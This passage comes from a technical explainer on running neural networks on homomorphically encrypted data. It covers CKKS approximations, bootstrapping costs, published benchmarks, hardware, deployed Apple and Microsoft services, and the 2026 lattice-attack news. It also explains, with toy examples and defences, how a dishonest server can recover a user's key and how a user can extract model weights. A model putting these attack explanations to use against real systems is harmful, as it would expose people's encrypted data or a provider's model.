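Attention also uses softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential varies too much over a wide range of scores for a single polynomial to be practical. Fan and colleagues start with scores small enough to make the approximation easy, then double them in steps.

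Suppose two scores, divided by 4, give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Squaring these gives 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing by their sum gives 0.69 and 0.31, which are the probabilities for the scores divided by 2. Repeating the step gives 0.84 and 0.16, the probabilities for the original scores. Each step needs a division, which the server approximates with another polynomial. Most of Llama's layers need two steps, but the last needs five.

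### Budgeting levels and placing bootstraps

The developer next adds up the levels. Kun's fraud detector, a small network, has 15 levels. Its three matrix products take at least one level each, which leaves at most 12 for its two sigmoid functions.

Larger networks need bootstraps, and their placement matters because each bootstrap refreshes only one ciphertext, while wider data can fill several. Each layer of Llama-3-8B widens its data from 4,096 values per token to 14,336 and then narrows it again. *MOAI* (2026), a system for running transformers under CKKS, refreshes the data three times per layer, always when it is 4,096 values wide. In its timings for a single input token, each refresh takes a little over a second of GPU time, and the matrix products that widen and narrow the data take about 18 of the layer's 24 seconds.

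A ciphertext with more levels left has a larger modulus and takes longer to process, so developers try to do the widest matrix products when few levels remain. When Fan and colleagues shortened SiLU's polynomial, they saved 0.21 seconds on SiLU itself and 0.11 seconds in the rest of the block.

Bootstrapping has a small effect on accuracy. Fan and colleagues measured an error of about 0.0001 at a typical bootstrap, well below the errors they allowed in their polynomials, but they didn't include accumulated noise in their search for tolerances. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect on Llama-3-8B and found a relative error of 0.00035 in the last layer's output.

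Bootstrapping can take most of the time in a wide activation step. In the GELU comparison above, refreshing 32,768 values took 220 to 262 seconds with the polynomial methods, while evaluating the polynomial took 8 to 16 seconds. Zhang and colleagues cut the total from at least 228 seconds to 77 by refreshing the ciphertext and applying the function in a single procedure.

### From handwritten digits to transformers

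CryptoNets, a 2016 system from Microsoft Research, classified encrypted images of handwritten digits with about 99% accuracy, using a network designed for encryption. Its activation function was x², which takes one multiplication and needs no approximation, and the network was shallow enough to run without bootstrapping. It processed 4,096 images at once, which gave it high throughput, but a user with one image still had to wait minutes.

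Squaring works poorly in deep networks because values larger than 1 grow rapidly from layer to layer. Later systems therefore approximated standard activation functions and relied on bootstrapping. Orion, a compiler by Ebel, Garimella and Reagen, places bootstraps automatically. Its abstract, as listed on Wizwand, reports a speed-up of 2.38 times over earlier work on ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier. Orion also ran a 50-layer version on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and an object detector with 139 million weights.

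Researchers then turned to transformers. Much of this work has used BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights that classifies text but doesn't generate it. *THOR*, by Moon, Yoo and colleagues, ran it on 128 encrypted tokens in 10.4 minutes on one GPU. Its method multiplies matrices along their diagonals and fills every slot, which cut the slow key-conversion steps in attention by a factor of up to 14.5. According to a 2025 presentation of *THOR*, accuracy fell by 0.8% and NEXUS took 2.7 hours.

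Newer systems targeted the feedforward block, the part of each layer that widens and narrows the data. *LEAF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports running this block for BERT-base in 53.4 seconds, compared with 5,378 for NEXUS. The *FastFFN* poster has largely the same authors and matching ratios, so it probably describes the same method under another name. The poster also reports 3,138 seconds for MOAI.

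That hundredfold gain applies to a user with one text. NEXUS can process up to 32 texts together in 5,378 seconds, and MOAI can process up to 256 in 3,138 seconds, or about 12 seconds per text with a full batch. MOAI therefore has the better throughput. However, the texts in a batch normally have to come from one user, because each user's data is encrypted under a different key. A hospital with thousands of records could fill a batch, but a person with a phone usually couldn't.

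The poster also gives 614.8 seconds for THOR's feedforward block, nearly as long as Moon and colleagues reported for the entire network. Zhang and colleagues probably tested THOR on slower hardware or with different settings, so their ratios are more useful than their absolute times.

### Larger language models

Language models first process the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then write the answer one token at a time. Most results on encrypted data cover only prefill. The table shows measurements for prompts with 128 encrypted tokens.

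| Source | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | BERT-base | 1 GPU | 10.4 min |
| You and colleagues | BERT-base | 1 Nvidia H100 | 15.0 s |
| You and colleagues | BERT-base | 8 Nvidia H100s | 4.94 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 Nvidia RTX 4090s | 85 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 Nvidia H100 | 366.4 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 Nvidia H100 | 94.5 s |
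| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 Nvidia H100s | 25.3 s |

Better software accounts for much of the improvement. You et al. ran THOR's encrypted program, with its packing, polynomials and security settings unchanged, on the same type of GPU as in the original tests. The program took 24.6 seconds instead of 602.

The result from Park and colleagues covers a longer prompt than the others, with 4,096 tokens, but only the last 128 are encrypted. This would suit a user who asks a confidential question about a public document. The server processes the public part unencrypted, although the attention step still has to combine it with the encrypted part.

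Writing an answer takes much longer. Park and colleagues needed 33 seconds for each output token, so an answer of 130 tokens, about 100 words, would take more than an hour. Ordinary language models save work by storing intermediate results for earlier tokens, and *Cachemir* (2026) applies the same idea to encrypted models. Its comparisons with competing systems are estimates, because it calculates their times from operation counts instead of running them.

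Choosing the next token is also difficult, because the server has to find the highest score in the vocabulary without seeing any of the scores. MOAI does this for 128,256 scores in 2.5 seconds. Kun writes that all the systems he knows of avoid running the loop on the server by sending each result back to the user's device, which decrypts it and prepares the next step. Sorting and searching are difficult for the same reason, and polynomials handle them badly. In the survey *SoK*, Xue, Xin and colleagues (2026) classified ten approaches to FHE by whether they could support programs that mix such steps with arithmetic, and considered three promising.

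Two other 2026 surveys differ on how far the field has come. Pindado, Spendlhofer and colleagues concluded in *SoK of Private Deep Neural Network Inference with Approximate Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (January) that time and memory limit FHE to "severely reduced models and datasets". In *SoK*, which first appeared in May, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues counted 20 CKKS systems that had run complete language models with up to 8 billion weights.

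The second survey shows that the first set the limit on size too low, at least for research demonstrations. The two largely agree on practicality. Al Badawi and colleagues estimate that encrypted inference is about 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference, and call it impractical for many uses in which a person waits for the answer. They also found that only 20% of the implementations both kept the whole prompt encrypted and ran a standard model without retraining it or replacing parts of it.

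### A common benchmark

The table above mixes different GPUs, models and kinds of prompt, so it is hard to tell which method is best. HomomorphicEncryption.org, an industry and research group, supports a benchmark suite meant to fix this. According to FHE Benchmarking's *A New Benchmarking Suite for FHE*, the suite records running time, memory, storage, communication and accuracy, and the organisers supply the measurement code.

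The suite's coverage of neural networks is still basic. In April 2026, FHE Benchmarking's *ML Inference Workload* specified only one dataset, the MNIST images of handwritten digits, with more models and datasets planned. Entrants classify one image or a batch of 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and must justify a security level of at least 128 bits, meaning that the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. A batch passes if 90% of the answers are correct, a low threshold for a task on which CryptoNets reached about 99% ten years earlier. Results on this task are therefore of little use for judging the systems in the table.

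### What the HEIR timings measure

Google's HEIR compiler automates much of the conversion described above. A developer manually exports a trained network and marks which inputs are secret, and also states the range of values entering each activation function. HEIR then generates a program for an existing encryption library.

In August 2026, Kun (2026), in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, presented four networks compiled this way. Kun's companion article gives the timings:

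| Network | Encrypted, one CPU thread | Encrypted, one GPU | Unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud detector, 3 layers | 2 s | – | 0.5 ms |
| Network intrusion detector | 30 s | – | – |
| Content recommender | 5 min | about 0.5 s | 10 ms |
| Wake-word detector, 10 layers | 20 min | – | – |

The fraud detector gives the most direct comparison, because both versions processed a single transaction on a CPU. The encrypted version was about 4,000 times slower, and its first matrix product took about 1.2 of its 2 seconds. This is a favourable case for FHE, because the 82 input numbers fit in one ciphertext and the network needs no bootstrapping.

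The slowdown for the recommender depends on which hardware is compared. Kun calculates a slowdown of 50 times by comparing half a second on a GPU with 10 milliseconds unencrypted. However, the encrypted version ran on a data-centre GPU similar to an H100, and the unencrypted one on a CPU. With both on CPUs, the encrypted version takes 5 minutes, a slowdown of 30,000 times. The smaller ratio is useful to a company estimating how long its users will wait, but it understates the hardware cost, because a GPU could serve many unencrypted requests in the half second it takes to serve one encrypted request.

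All the unencrypted times are for one input at a time. Servers usually process inputs in batches, which takes less time per input, so the slowdown for a busy service would be larger than these times suggest. The encrypted times exclude network time and the one-time work of creating and uploading each user's keys. For the fraud detector, they also exclude about half a second that the server spends once to prepare the weights.

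Kun gives no unencrypted time for the wake-word detector, and he says it has performance problems that he knows how to fix. Twenty minutes is still far too slow for a device that has to respond when someone speaks. Jakuš and Džapo's microcontroller ran a different wake-word network in 228 milliseconds without its accelerator, so sending the sound to a server would not make detection faster. The reason to use FHE here is that the model's owner can keep the model off the device.

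Kun thinks encrypted computation is impractical for networks with billions of weights and looks instead for tasks that smaller models handle well. One candidate is letting a manufacturer diagnose a factory's machine without learning how much the machine produces. Some of these tasks don't need fast results. One practitioner told Kun that if a client needs a report once a month, the computation can take a week.

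### What faster hardware speeds up

Most of the time in CKKS goes into arithmetic on very long polynomials with very large coefficients. Directly multiplying two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each takes about 4.3 billion multiplications. Multiplying the polynomials' values at 65,536 points is much faster, and uses the same principle as packing. Each conversion between coefficients and values, called a number-theoretic transform, takes about half a million multiplications, and FHE chips devote much of their circuitry to it.

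The coefficients can be more than a thousand bits long, but processors work on numbers of 32 or 64 bits, so programs store each coefficient as its remainders after division by many small primes. With the primes 7 and 11, for example, the number 38 becomes (3, 5). Doubling each remainder gives (6, 10), which stands for 76. The remainders don't affect each other, so a chip can process them in parallel. You et al. use 47 such primes for a fresh ciphertext.

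Intel's Heracles chip does arithmetic on encrypted data with 8,192 parallel units. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*, it was 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Intel Xeon processor on seven basic operations of fully homomorphic encryption. The chip runs at 1.2 gigahertz and draws 176 watts. It has 48 gigabytes of fast memory and plugs into an ordinary server as a card.

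Whole networks will speed up by less, because they also do work outside those seven operations. In Fan and colleagues' adaptation of the earlier packing method, putting the weights in the right order took 11.0 of the 44.1 seconds that a layer spent on matrix products. A chip that did all the other work instantly would make these products only four times faster. Better software can reduce the work that the chip doesn't speed up, as their own packing method did.

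Moving data also limits speed. Each rotation reads a large evaluation key from memory, and each matrix product reads encoded weights. You et al. ran BERT-base on two Nvidia GPUs, the RTX 5090 and the H100. The RTX 5090 can do about three times as many integer operations per second, but the H100 has nearly twice the memory bandwidth. The H100 took 15.0 seconds and the RTX 5090 took 17.8. They attribute most of the difference to steps that read large keys and weights. Heracles' 48 gigabytes of memory would hold one user's keys for the largest HEIR examples, with little room for anything else.

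Adding more chips also speeds up the computation less than proportionally. Eight H100s ran all of BERT-base about three times as fast as one. Rotations and bootstraps contain steps that combine the remainders for different primes, so chips that share the work have to exchange data. One bootstrap took 18.8 milliseconds on a single H100 and 11.5 on eight. Some steps, such as the bootstraps inside softmax, also have to run one after another.

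Intel compared Heracles with a CPU, which also makes the gain look larger than a data centre would get, since many encrypted networks already run on GPUs. Kun's recommender ran about 600 times faster on a GPU than on one CPU thread. Heracles may well be faster than GPUs too, but probably by a much smaller factor than over the Xeon.

Chips for TFHE, the scheme that refreshes each small number separately, face a similar memory problem. In *YATA*, Matsuoka and Sato (2026) built a chip for blind rotation, the slowest step in a TFHE refresh, and compressed the key so that the chip has less data to read. It completes one blind rotation in 0.32 milliseconds. At that speed, applying an activation function to the 14,336 values that one token produces in a layer of Llama-3-8B would take about 4.6 seconds if the chip handled them one at a time.

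## What encrypted computation asks of the device and leaves unprotected

In encrypted inference, the server does nearly all the arithmetic, but the device still has to generate the keys, encrypt and send its inputs, and decrypt the answers. On a desktop processor this is quick. When Kun ran the fraud detector, encryption took 19 milliseconds and decryption half a millisecond, compared with 2 seconds for the server's part.

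Small processors are slower and have much less memory. In 2021, Natarajan and Dai tested SEAL-Embedded, their CKKS encryption library for such devices. Using 136 kilobytes of working memory, it encrypted 2,048 numbers, enough for the wake-word detector's features, in 77 milliseconds on an Arm Cortex-A7, a modest processor for connected appliances, and in 737 milliseconds on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller. Jakuš and Džapo's chip, which is somewhat faster than that microcontroller, took 228 milliseconds to run its whole network without the accelerator, so a small device may need longer to encrypt a sound than to analyse it.

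### How much the device has to send

Natarajan and Dai used polynomials with 4,096 coefficients. If the modulus consists of three 30-bit primes and each remainder takes four bytes, a ciphertext takes about 98 kilobytes, while the 2,048 numbers it encrypts would take about 8 kilobytes unencrypted. A modulus that small allows only one or two multiplications in a row, far too few for a ten-layer network.

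More levels require a larger modulus, which requires longer polynomials. The fraud detector has a modulus of about 390 bits and probably uses 16,384 coefficients. Its ciphertext would then take about 1.6 megabytes to carry 82 numbers, which occupy 328 bytes unencrypted. Jakuš and Džapo's microcontroller has 512 kilobytes of working memory, about a third of the ciphertext's size. A device with too little memory can compute the part of the ciphertext for one prime at a time and send each part before starting the next.

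The device can also halve the upload. Half of a fresh ciphertext is the random mask, so the device can send the short seed it used to generate the mask and let the server regenerate it. The remaining 0.8 megabytes would take about 6 seconds over a one-megabit-per-second radio link. The answer is smaller because the server can discard the unused levels before it replies. With only the 30-bit base left, the fraud detector's answer would be about 120 kilobytes.

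### Hybrid homomorphic encryption

Hybrid homomorphic encryption removes most of this traffic. The device encrypts its data with a lightweight cipher, whose ciphertexts are no larger than the data, and the server converts them into FHE ciphertexts.

Suitable light ciphers use a secret key and a counter to compute a keystream, a sequence of random-looking numbers, and add it to the message. Suppose the message is 2, the keystream number is 9 and arithmetic is modulo 10. The device sends 2 + 9 = 11, which is 1 modulo 10. It has already sent the server the light cipher's key, encrypted under FHE, which it does only once. The server uses this encrypted key to compute the keystream, which gives an FHE encryption of 9, and subtracts it from the 1. The result is an FHE encryption of −8, which is 2 modulo 10.

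Since the server must run the cipher under encryption, the cipher should need few multiplications in a row. AES, the usual cipher for ordinary encryption, relies on table look-ups that are slow under FHE. Pasta, a cipher designed for this purpose, uses addition and multiplication modulo a prime. In its four-round version, each of the first three rounds adds to each number the square of its neighbour, and the last round cubes every number, which makes five multiplications in a row.

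Chan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *HHEML*, built Pasta into a reconfigurable chip that draws about 1.5 watts, and tested it on the MNIST images. An image takes up about 3 kilobytes, encrypted or not. The device took 6.5 milliseconds, compared with 356 milliseconds using GuardML, an earlier software system.

The server's time did not change. On a laptop processor, the server needed 9,397.5 seconds, more than two and a half hours, to convert the ciphertexts and another 54.9 seconds to run the network. The 350 milliseconds that Chan and colleagues saved is about 0.004% of the total, which contradicts their conclusion that the main bottleneck in such systems is on the client side. The conversion would have to be 171 times faster to take no longer than running the network.

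They also describe the server turning the result back into a light ciphertext, so that the device never has to handle FHE. That can't work as described, because only the holder of the FHE key can remove the FHE layer, even if the server adds a keystream to the result under encryption. The device still has to perform an FHE decryption, though this takes the least computation of its tasks.

### Evaluation keys

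Hybrid encryption doesn't shrink the evaluation keys either, and for large programs these are the main burden on the device. The largest HEIR examples need 40 GiB (43 gigabytes) of keys per user, and Kun puts the best encrypted language models at hundreds of GiB. Only the device can make these keys, since they encrypt its secret key. At the rate Natarajan and Dai measured on the Cortex-M4, making 43 gigabytes of ciphertext would take nearly four days. Uploading it over a home connection at 20 megabits per second would take almost five hours, or half that if the device sends seeds in place of the masks. The device makes and sends each key only once, but few battery-powered products could do it.

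The server then has to store the keys. A million users at 40 GiB each need about 43 petabytes, which fills some 2,150 drives of 20 terabytes and costs over a million dollars at Kun's price of $500 per drive. Kun estimates 512 drives and about $250,000, which is about four times too low.

Memory is a tighter limit than storage. When a request arrives, the server has to copy that user's keys to the GPU, which Kun estimates takes hundreds of milliseconds, about as long as the fastest computations. While one user's keys fill the GPU's memory, it can't serve anyone else. A program that avoids bootstrapping might need only 1 GiB of keys, so one large GPU could hold the keys of about 50 users. Kun doesn't expect newer schemes to help much, since those that may compute faster tend to need larger keys.

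### Services in use

Apple and Microsoft run FHE services for the general public by keeping the encrypted part of the work very small.

*Combining Machine Learning and Homomorphic Encryption in the Apple Ecosystem* (2024) describes how Apple's photo search recognises landmarks in a user's pictures. A neural network on the phone finds the part of a photo that may show a landmark and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar pictures get similar lists. The phone rounds these numbers to 8 bits, encrypts them with BFV and sends them to a server. The server multiplies the encrypted numbers by the embeddings of known landmarks and returns encrypted similarity scores, which the phone decrypts to choose a match.

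The neural networks run on the phone, on unencrypted data. The server only computes weighted sums with known weights, which is easy to do under FHE. Even so, comparing a photo with every landmark would take too long, so Apple sorts the landmarks into groups and the phone sends the server the group to search. The choice of group reveals something about the photo. To hide whose photo it is, the phone sends the request through a relay run by another company, and Apple mixes in fake requests to make the real ones harder to single out.

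Apple's caller lookup uses private information retrieval to show who is calling, or that a number is probably spam, without revealing the number to the company that owns the database. Suppose the database holds the entries 4, 7 and 5, and the phone wants the second. The phone sends encryptions of 0, 1 and 0. The server computes 0 × 4 + 1 × 7 + 0 × 5 and returns an encrypted 7. As in any encrypted search, the server has to process every entry.

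Microsoft's Edge browser checks saved passwords against lists of leaked ones. In the design Microsoft's researchers described in 2021, the server first helps the browser scramble the username and password with a key that only the server holds, without the server seeing either. The browser encrypts the scrambled value under FHE. The server compares it with leaked credentials scrambled the same way and returns an encrypted yes or no.

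In each service, only the device needs the answer, and Kun considers this close to a requirement. He gives fingerprint login as an example that doesn't meet it. The server has to know whether the fingerprint matched, but only the phone can decrypt the result, and a thief's phone would falsely report a match.

Kun's other tests are whether both sides have secrets worth protecting and whether few people use the service at once. If only the user's data is sensitive, it is simpler to run the model on the device. Google Maps did this with location history in late 2024, partly because police had been serving warrants for the data. Apple's services seem to fail the test on user numbers, but they need no bootstrapping, so their keys are far smaller than those in the large HEIR examples. Kun sees room for biometrics in rare events such as enrolling a new employee or recovering an account, when a long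 wait matters less and only a few people's keys need to be in memory.

### A server that computes something else

Encryption hides the data from the server but doesn't make the server run the right program. In the toy cipher, the server could ignore the user's input and return the pair (0, 300), which decrypts to 300 and represents an answer of 3. The device can't tell that this answer is unrelated to the input. More subtly, an operator could save money by running a smaller model than the one it advertises.

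A zero-knowledge proof can address this. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a server can prove that it ran a particular model without publishing the weights. The server commits to the weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them, then proves for each input that the answer follows from those weights.

Such proofs are possible because checking a computation can take much less work than doing it. Multiplying two matrices A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns, takes about 69 billion multiplications. To check a claimed product C, the device can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proofs of inference combine similar checks for every layer and add cryptography that hides the weights and shortens the proof.

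Proving that a model was run correctly takes far more computation than checking the proof. zkCNN (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) took 88.3 seconds to prove one run of an image classifier with 15 million weights, and the 341-kilobyte proof took 59 milliseconds to check. zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. A phone could easily check either proof, but in both systems the server receives the input unencrypted.

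Verifiable FHE combines the two protections by proving that the server did the right arithmetic on ciphertexts. This is much harder, because the proof has to cover all the polynomial arithmetic that encryption adds. In 2024, Thibault and Walter proved a single TFHE bootstrap in just under 20 minutes on a large cloud server. An ordinary processor performs the bootstrap in roughly ten milliseconds, so the proof took about 100,000 times as long. Each token needs 14,336 activations in one layer of Llama-3-8B. At one bootstrap per activation, proving them one after another at that speed would take more than six months.

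Until such proofs become much faster, users must rely on weaker evidence. One option is attestation, in which the server's hardware signs a statement of which software it is running. This shifts trust from the operator to the maker of the server's chip. A user can also mix in test inputs with known answers, which the server can't tell from real ones because all inputs are encrypted. If the server cheats on a tenth of its requests, 30 such tests will catch it about 96% of the time. The user needs an independent source of correct answers to run these tests.

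Proofs can also solve the fingerprint problem, where the server has to verify the phone's result. The phone would prove, without revealing its key, that the result it reports is the decryption of the server's ciphertext. Kun has heard that this is possible but hard to scale to schemes such as CKKS, and it adds to the waiting time.

### Answers that reveal the key

A dishonest server can also try to learn the secret key from how the device responds. The basic security proofs for FHE cover an attacker who sees ciphertexts but never learns what they decrypt to. An attacker who does learn this may be able to break the encryption.

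The toy cipher, with its secret key of 7, shows how the attack works. The server sends the made-up ciphertext (1, 56), which decrypts to 56 − 7 = 49 and rounds to an answer of 0. Then it sends (1, 57), which decrypts to 50 and, if halves round up, gives an answer of 1. Only a key of 7 makes the answer change from 0 to 1 at exactly that point, so a server that detects the change can work out the key. The server doesn't need to receive the answer directly, because a speaker that wakes up, or an app that shows an error message and asks for the result again, reveals it. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so the attack takes many more ciphertexts, but the method is the same. The defence is to keep the device's observable behaviour from depending on the answer, or to require proof that each ciphertext is legitimate before decrypting it.

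CKKS has a further weakness, demonstrated by Li and Micciancio in 2021, that even a server that computes honestly can exploit. CKKS leaves noise in the decrypted answer, and sharing that answer can reveal the key. Suppose the ciphertext is (123, 64) and the device reads the answer as 203 without rounding it to 200. If the device shares that number, anyone with the ciphertext can compute 64 − 203 = −139, which is 861 modulo 1,000. This is exactly 123 times the key modulo 1,000, with no noise to hide the key, so the key must be 7.

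With an exact scheme, the shared answer would be just 2, and the noise would stay unknown. But an exact scheme can still reveal something about the noise if the noise occasionally grows large enough to cause a wrong answer and an attacker sees the error.

The CKKS weakness doesn't affect a user who keeps the decrypted answer private, but it matters for one use of FHE that Kun suggests, in which two businesses pool data and share the resulting statistics. If they use CKKS and the key holder shares the decrypted numbers unmodified, the other business can recover the key and decrypt the data.

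The usual remedy is noise flooding, in which the device adds fresh random noise to the answer before sharing it. If the noise turns 203 into 216, the attacker calculates the wrong key, 576. The added noise has to be much larger than the noise it hides, and it makes the answer less precise. It also has to grow with the number of answers shared, because an attacker can average many noisy answers. Because the amount needed for a full security proof removes so much precision, *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures*, by Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues, examines what smaller amounts achieve against practical attacks. A developer who chooses a smaller amount is assuming that nobody will find a better attack.

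### Answers that reveal the model

FHE keeps the weights on the server, but the user still receives the model's answers. A user who can query a single unit without its non-linear step can work out its weights from those answers. An input of all zeros returns the constant b, and an input with a single 1 and the rest zeros returns b plus one weight. With the fraud detector's 82 inputs, 83 queries would reveal b and every weight. For a deeper network, the user would need many more queries to recover the weights, or could train an imitation on the answers.

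Encryption makes this theft harder to stop. An ordinary service can look for suspicious patterns in its customers' queries, but a server that computes on ciphertexts can only count requests. The server could also return only the label, such as "fraud", instead of the scores. But finding the highest score under encryption is slow, so the simplest systems return all the scores. Kun's fraud detector returns both of its final scores to several decimal places.

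The returned ciphertext can reveal even more than the answer. In the toy example, the server multiplies (123, 64) by a secret weight of 4 and returns (492, 256). The user chose the mask 123, so they can divide 492 by it to recover the weight. To prevent this, the server has to add a fresh encryption of zero, with enough noise to hide how it computed the result. This step adds little computation compared with the rest, but a developer has to remember to include it.

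### The device that holds the key

The secret key and the unencrypted input stay on the device. Malware that reads the device's memory gets both, even though the server handles only encrypted data. One key normally protects many requests, so an attacker who extracts it can also decrypt everything the device has sent under it, if the server or an eavesdropper kept the ciphertexts.

An attacker with physical access may be able to recover the key without reading the memory. Measuring the chip's power use while it encrypts can reveal the noise, and the attacker can then compute the key from the ciphertext with the same calculation that recovers it from a shared CKKS answer. This matters more for a camera on a street pole than for a phone in a pocket.

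### The November 2026 lattice results

All FHE schemes in use rely on lattice problems, so progress against those problems would threaten all of them. On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results that an internal Claude model had found. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, the kind that ring-LWE relies on, with a running time that is quasi-polynomial in the size of the problem. When N doubles from 256 to 512, an attack that takes 2ᴺ steps goes from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² steps, while one that takes N to the power log₂N steps, a simple quasi-polynomial formula, goes only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

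The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) examined a quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for post-quantum key exchange and signatures. CIRG is a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports the panel's assessment that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would come nowhere near breaking the smallest versions. However, CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. The US standards agency NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also promised to move away from older encryption faster but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

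These reassurances concern key exchange and signatures and don't carry over to FHE. The advantage of Anthropic's algorithm grows as the polynomials get longer. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep their polynomials at 256 coefficients and become more secure by using more of them, a number called the rank. FHE normally keeps the rank at one and lengthens the polynomials instead, from 4,096 coefficients in SEAL-Embedded to 65,536 in large CKKS programs. The title of Anthropic's main paper, which thezvi quotes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, refers to lattices "of small rank over power-of-two cyclotomic rings". FHE schemes use these rings, which consist of polynomials with Xᴺ = −1 and N a power of two.

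This doesn't mean that FHE is broken. The attack needs a quasi-polynomial amount of computation, which still grows with N, so longer polynomials may make it even less practical. But a lower rank may reduce that computation, and FHE also uses much larger moduli than ML-KEM. Somebody would have to run the analysis with FHE's actual parameters to find out, and nobody appears to have published one by early December 2026.

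CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, counts BFV and CKKS among the affected schemes, but not GSW, an older and very slow scheme built on plain LWE. This grouping reflects the problem each scheme rests on but doesn't measure how much security any of them has lost. TFHE falls in between because its small ciphertexts use plain LWE, while part of its bootstrapping uses ring-LWE.

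Researchers have assessed an attack's effect on FHE more quickly before. In April 2024, Yilei Chen published a quantum attack on LWE, and the cryptographer Nigel Smart soon worked out what it would mean for FHE. According to a user's post in *The Paper*, a thread on the forum of the FHE library OpenFHE, Smart concluded that the attack would apply to BGV, whose modulus is large for its polynomial length, but would need to improve a good deal to reach TFHE. Eight days after publication, two researchers independently found a mistake that invalidated the attack (Schneier, 2024, *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*). Anthropic showed its 2026 results to several members of CIRG two weeks before publication, then released the proofs so that others could test them.

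Attacks that run on ordinary computers would be more urgent, but Anthropic found no improvement in such attacks against mainstream lattice systems. IT-Administrator mentions a separate recent attack on structured lattices that runs on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time and builds on an OpenAI result. Its effect on FHE parameters is also an open question.

CIRG recommends that users of the standards adopt hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. This works for exchanging a key but is hard to apply to FHE, because a server can only compute on a ciphertext in a scheme that supports computation, and the practical ones all use lattices. For this reason, Buterin wants researchers to develop other foundations, "at least as a backup". Meanwhile, designers could raise the rank, as ML-KEM does, or return to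 plain LWE. Both options make ciphertexts and keys larger, though Anthropic's other three papers increased its confidence in plain LWE.

The uncertainty matters most for data that has to stay secret for decades. Biometric Update warns that attackers can store encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once they have the computing power, and that a person can't replace a face or fingerprint the way they can a password. Users of an FHE server send it their ciphertexts, along with gigabytes of encryptions of their secret keys, so the server can store this data without intercepting anything.

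## Starting in a known state and proving it

Neither encrypted inference nor running the model on the device can protect a user whose device runs an attacker's software. A program can't reliably check itself for tampering, because an attacker who replaces the program also replaces the check. The checking has to start from a root of trust, something an attacker can't rewrite, which is usually a small program and a key that the manufacturer builds into the chip.

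### Secure boot

The chip checks each program's digital signature before running it. The maker signs programs with a private key, and the device checks them with the matching public key, which doesn't have to be secret. RSA can make such signatures. In a toy version with arithmetic modulo 33, the private key is 7 and the public key is 3:

1. The maker computes the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. Suppose it is 4.
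2. The maker raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, or 16 modulo 33. This is the signature.
3. The device raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, or 4 modulo 33. It also hashes the program itself and runs it only if the two numbers match.

If an attacker alters the program so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the device rejects the program. An attacker without the private key could find a new signature in this toy example by trying all 33 possibilities, but real RSA moduli have more than 600 digits, so there are far too many to try.

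Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes how a phone chains these checks. When the phone turns on, it runs the Boot ROM, a program that Apple writes into the chip during fabrication and nobody can change afterwards. The Boot ROM contains Apple's public key and uses it to check iBoot, the program that loads the operating system. iBoot then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system. If iBoot fails the Boot ROM's check, the phone stops and the owner has to restore it from a computer. The Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the phone's keys, checks its own software in the same way.

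Whether the chain covers the model depends on where the model is stored. Vakulenko explains that TensorFlow Lite Micro, software for running neural networks on microcontrollers, puts the model inside the device's main program, so one signature covers both. On larger devices the model is often a separate file, so the maker has to extend the checks to the file system. If another company supplies and updates the model, the device also needs a public key to check that company's signatures.

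These checks happen when software loads, so an intruder who later exploits a flaw in the running software can still change the weights in working memory. Restarting the device removes that change, and if the intruder also altered the stored software, the next check fails.

A valid signature shows that the model came from the maker unchanged, but not that it is a good model. A maker could sign Jakuš and Džapo's 8-bit network as easily as the more accurate full-precision one. Signing also doesn't stop adversarial sounds, since they fool the genuine model.

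### Flaws that no update can fix

Flaws in the Boot ROM can't be fixed because nobody can change it. In June 2026, the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an attack on the Boot ROM of several Apple chips. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) lists the chip in the HomePod mini, a smart speaker, as affected. An attacker needs physical access to the device but can then take control before the operating system starts.

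According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, the affected phones will have the flaw for as long as they are in use, and the most effective remedy is to buy a newer one. Paradigm Shift said the attack doesn't directly compromise the Secure Enclave, but warned that control of the boot process can enable other attacks.

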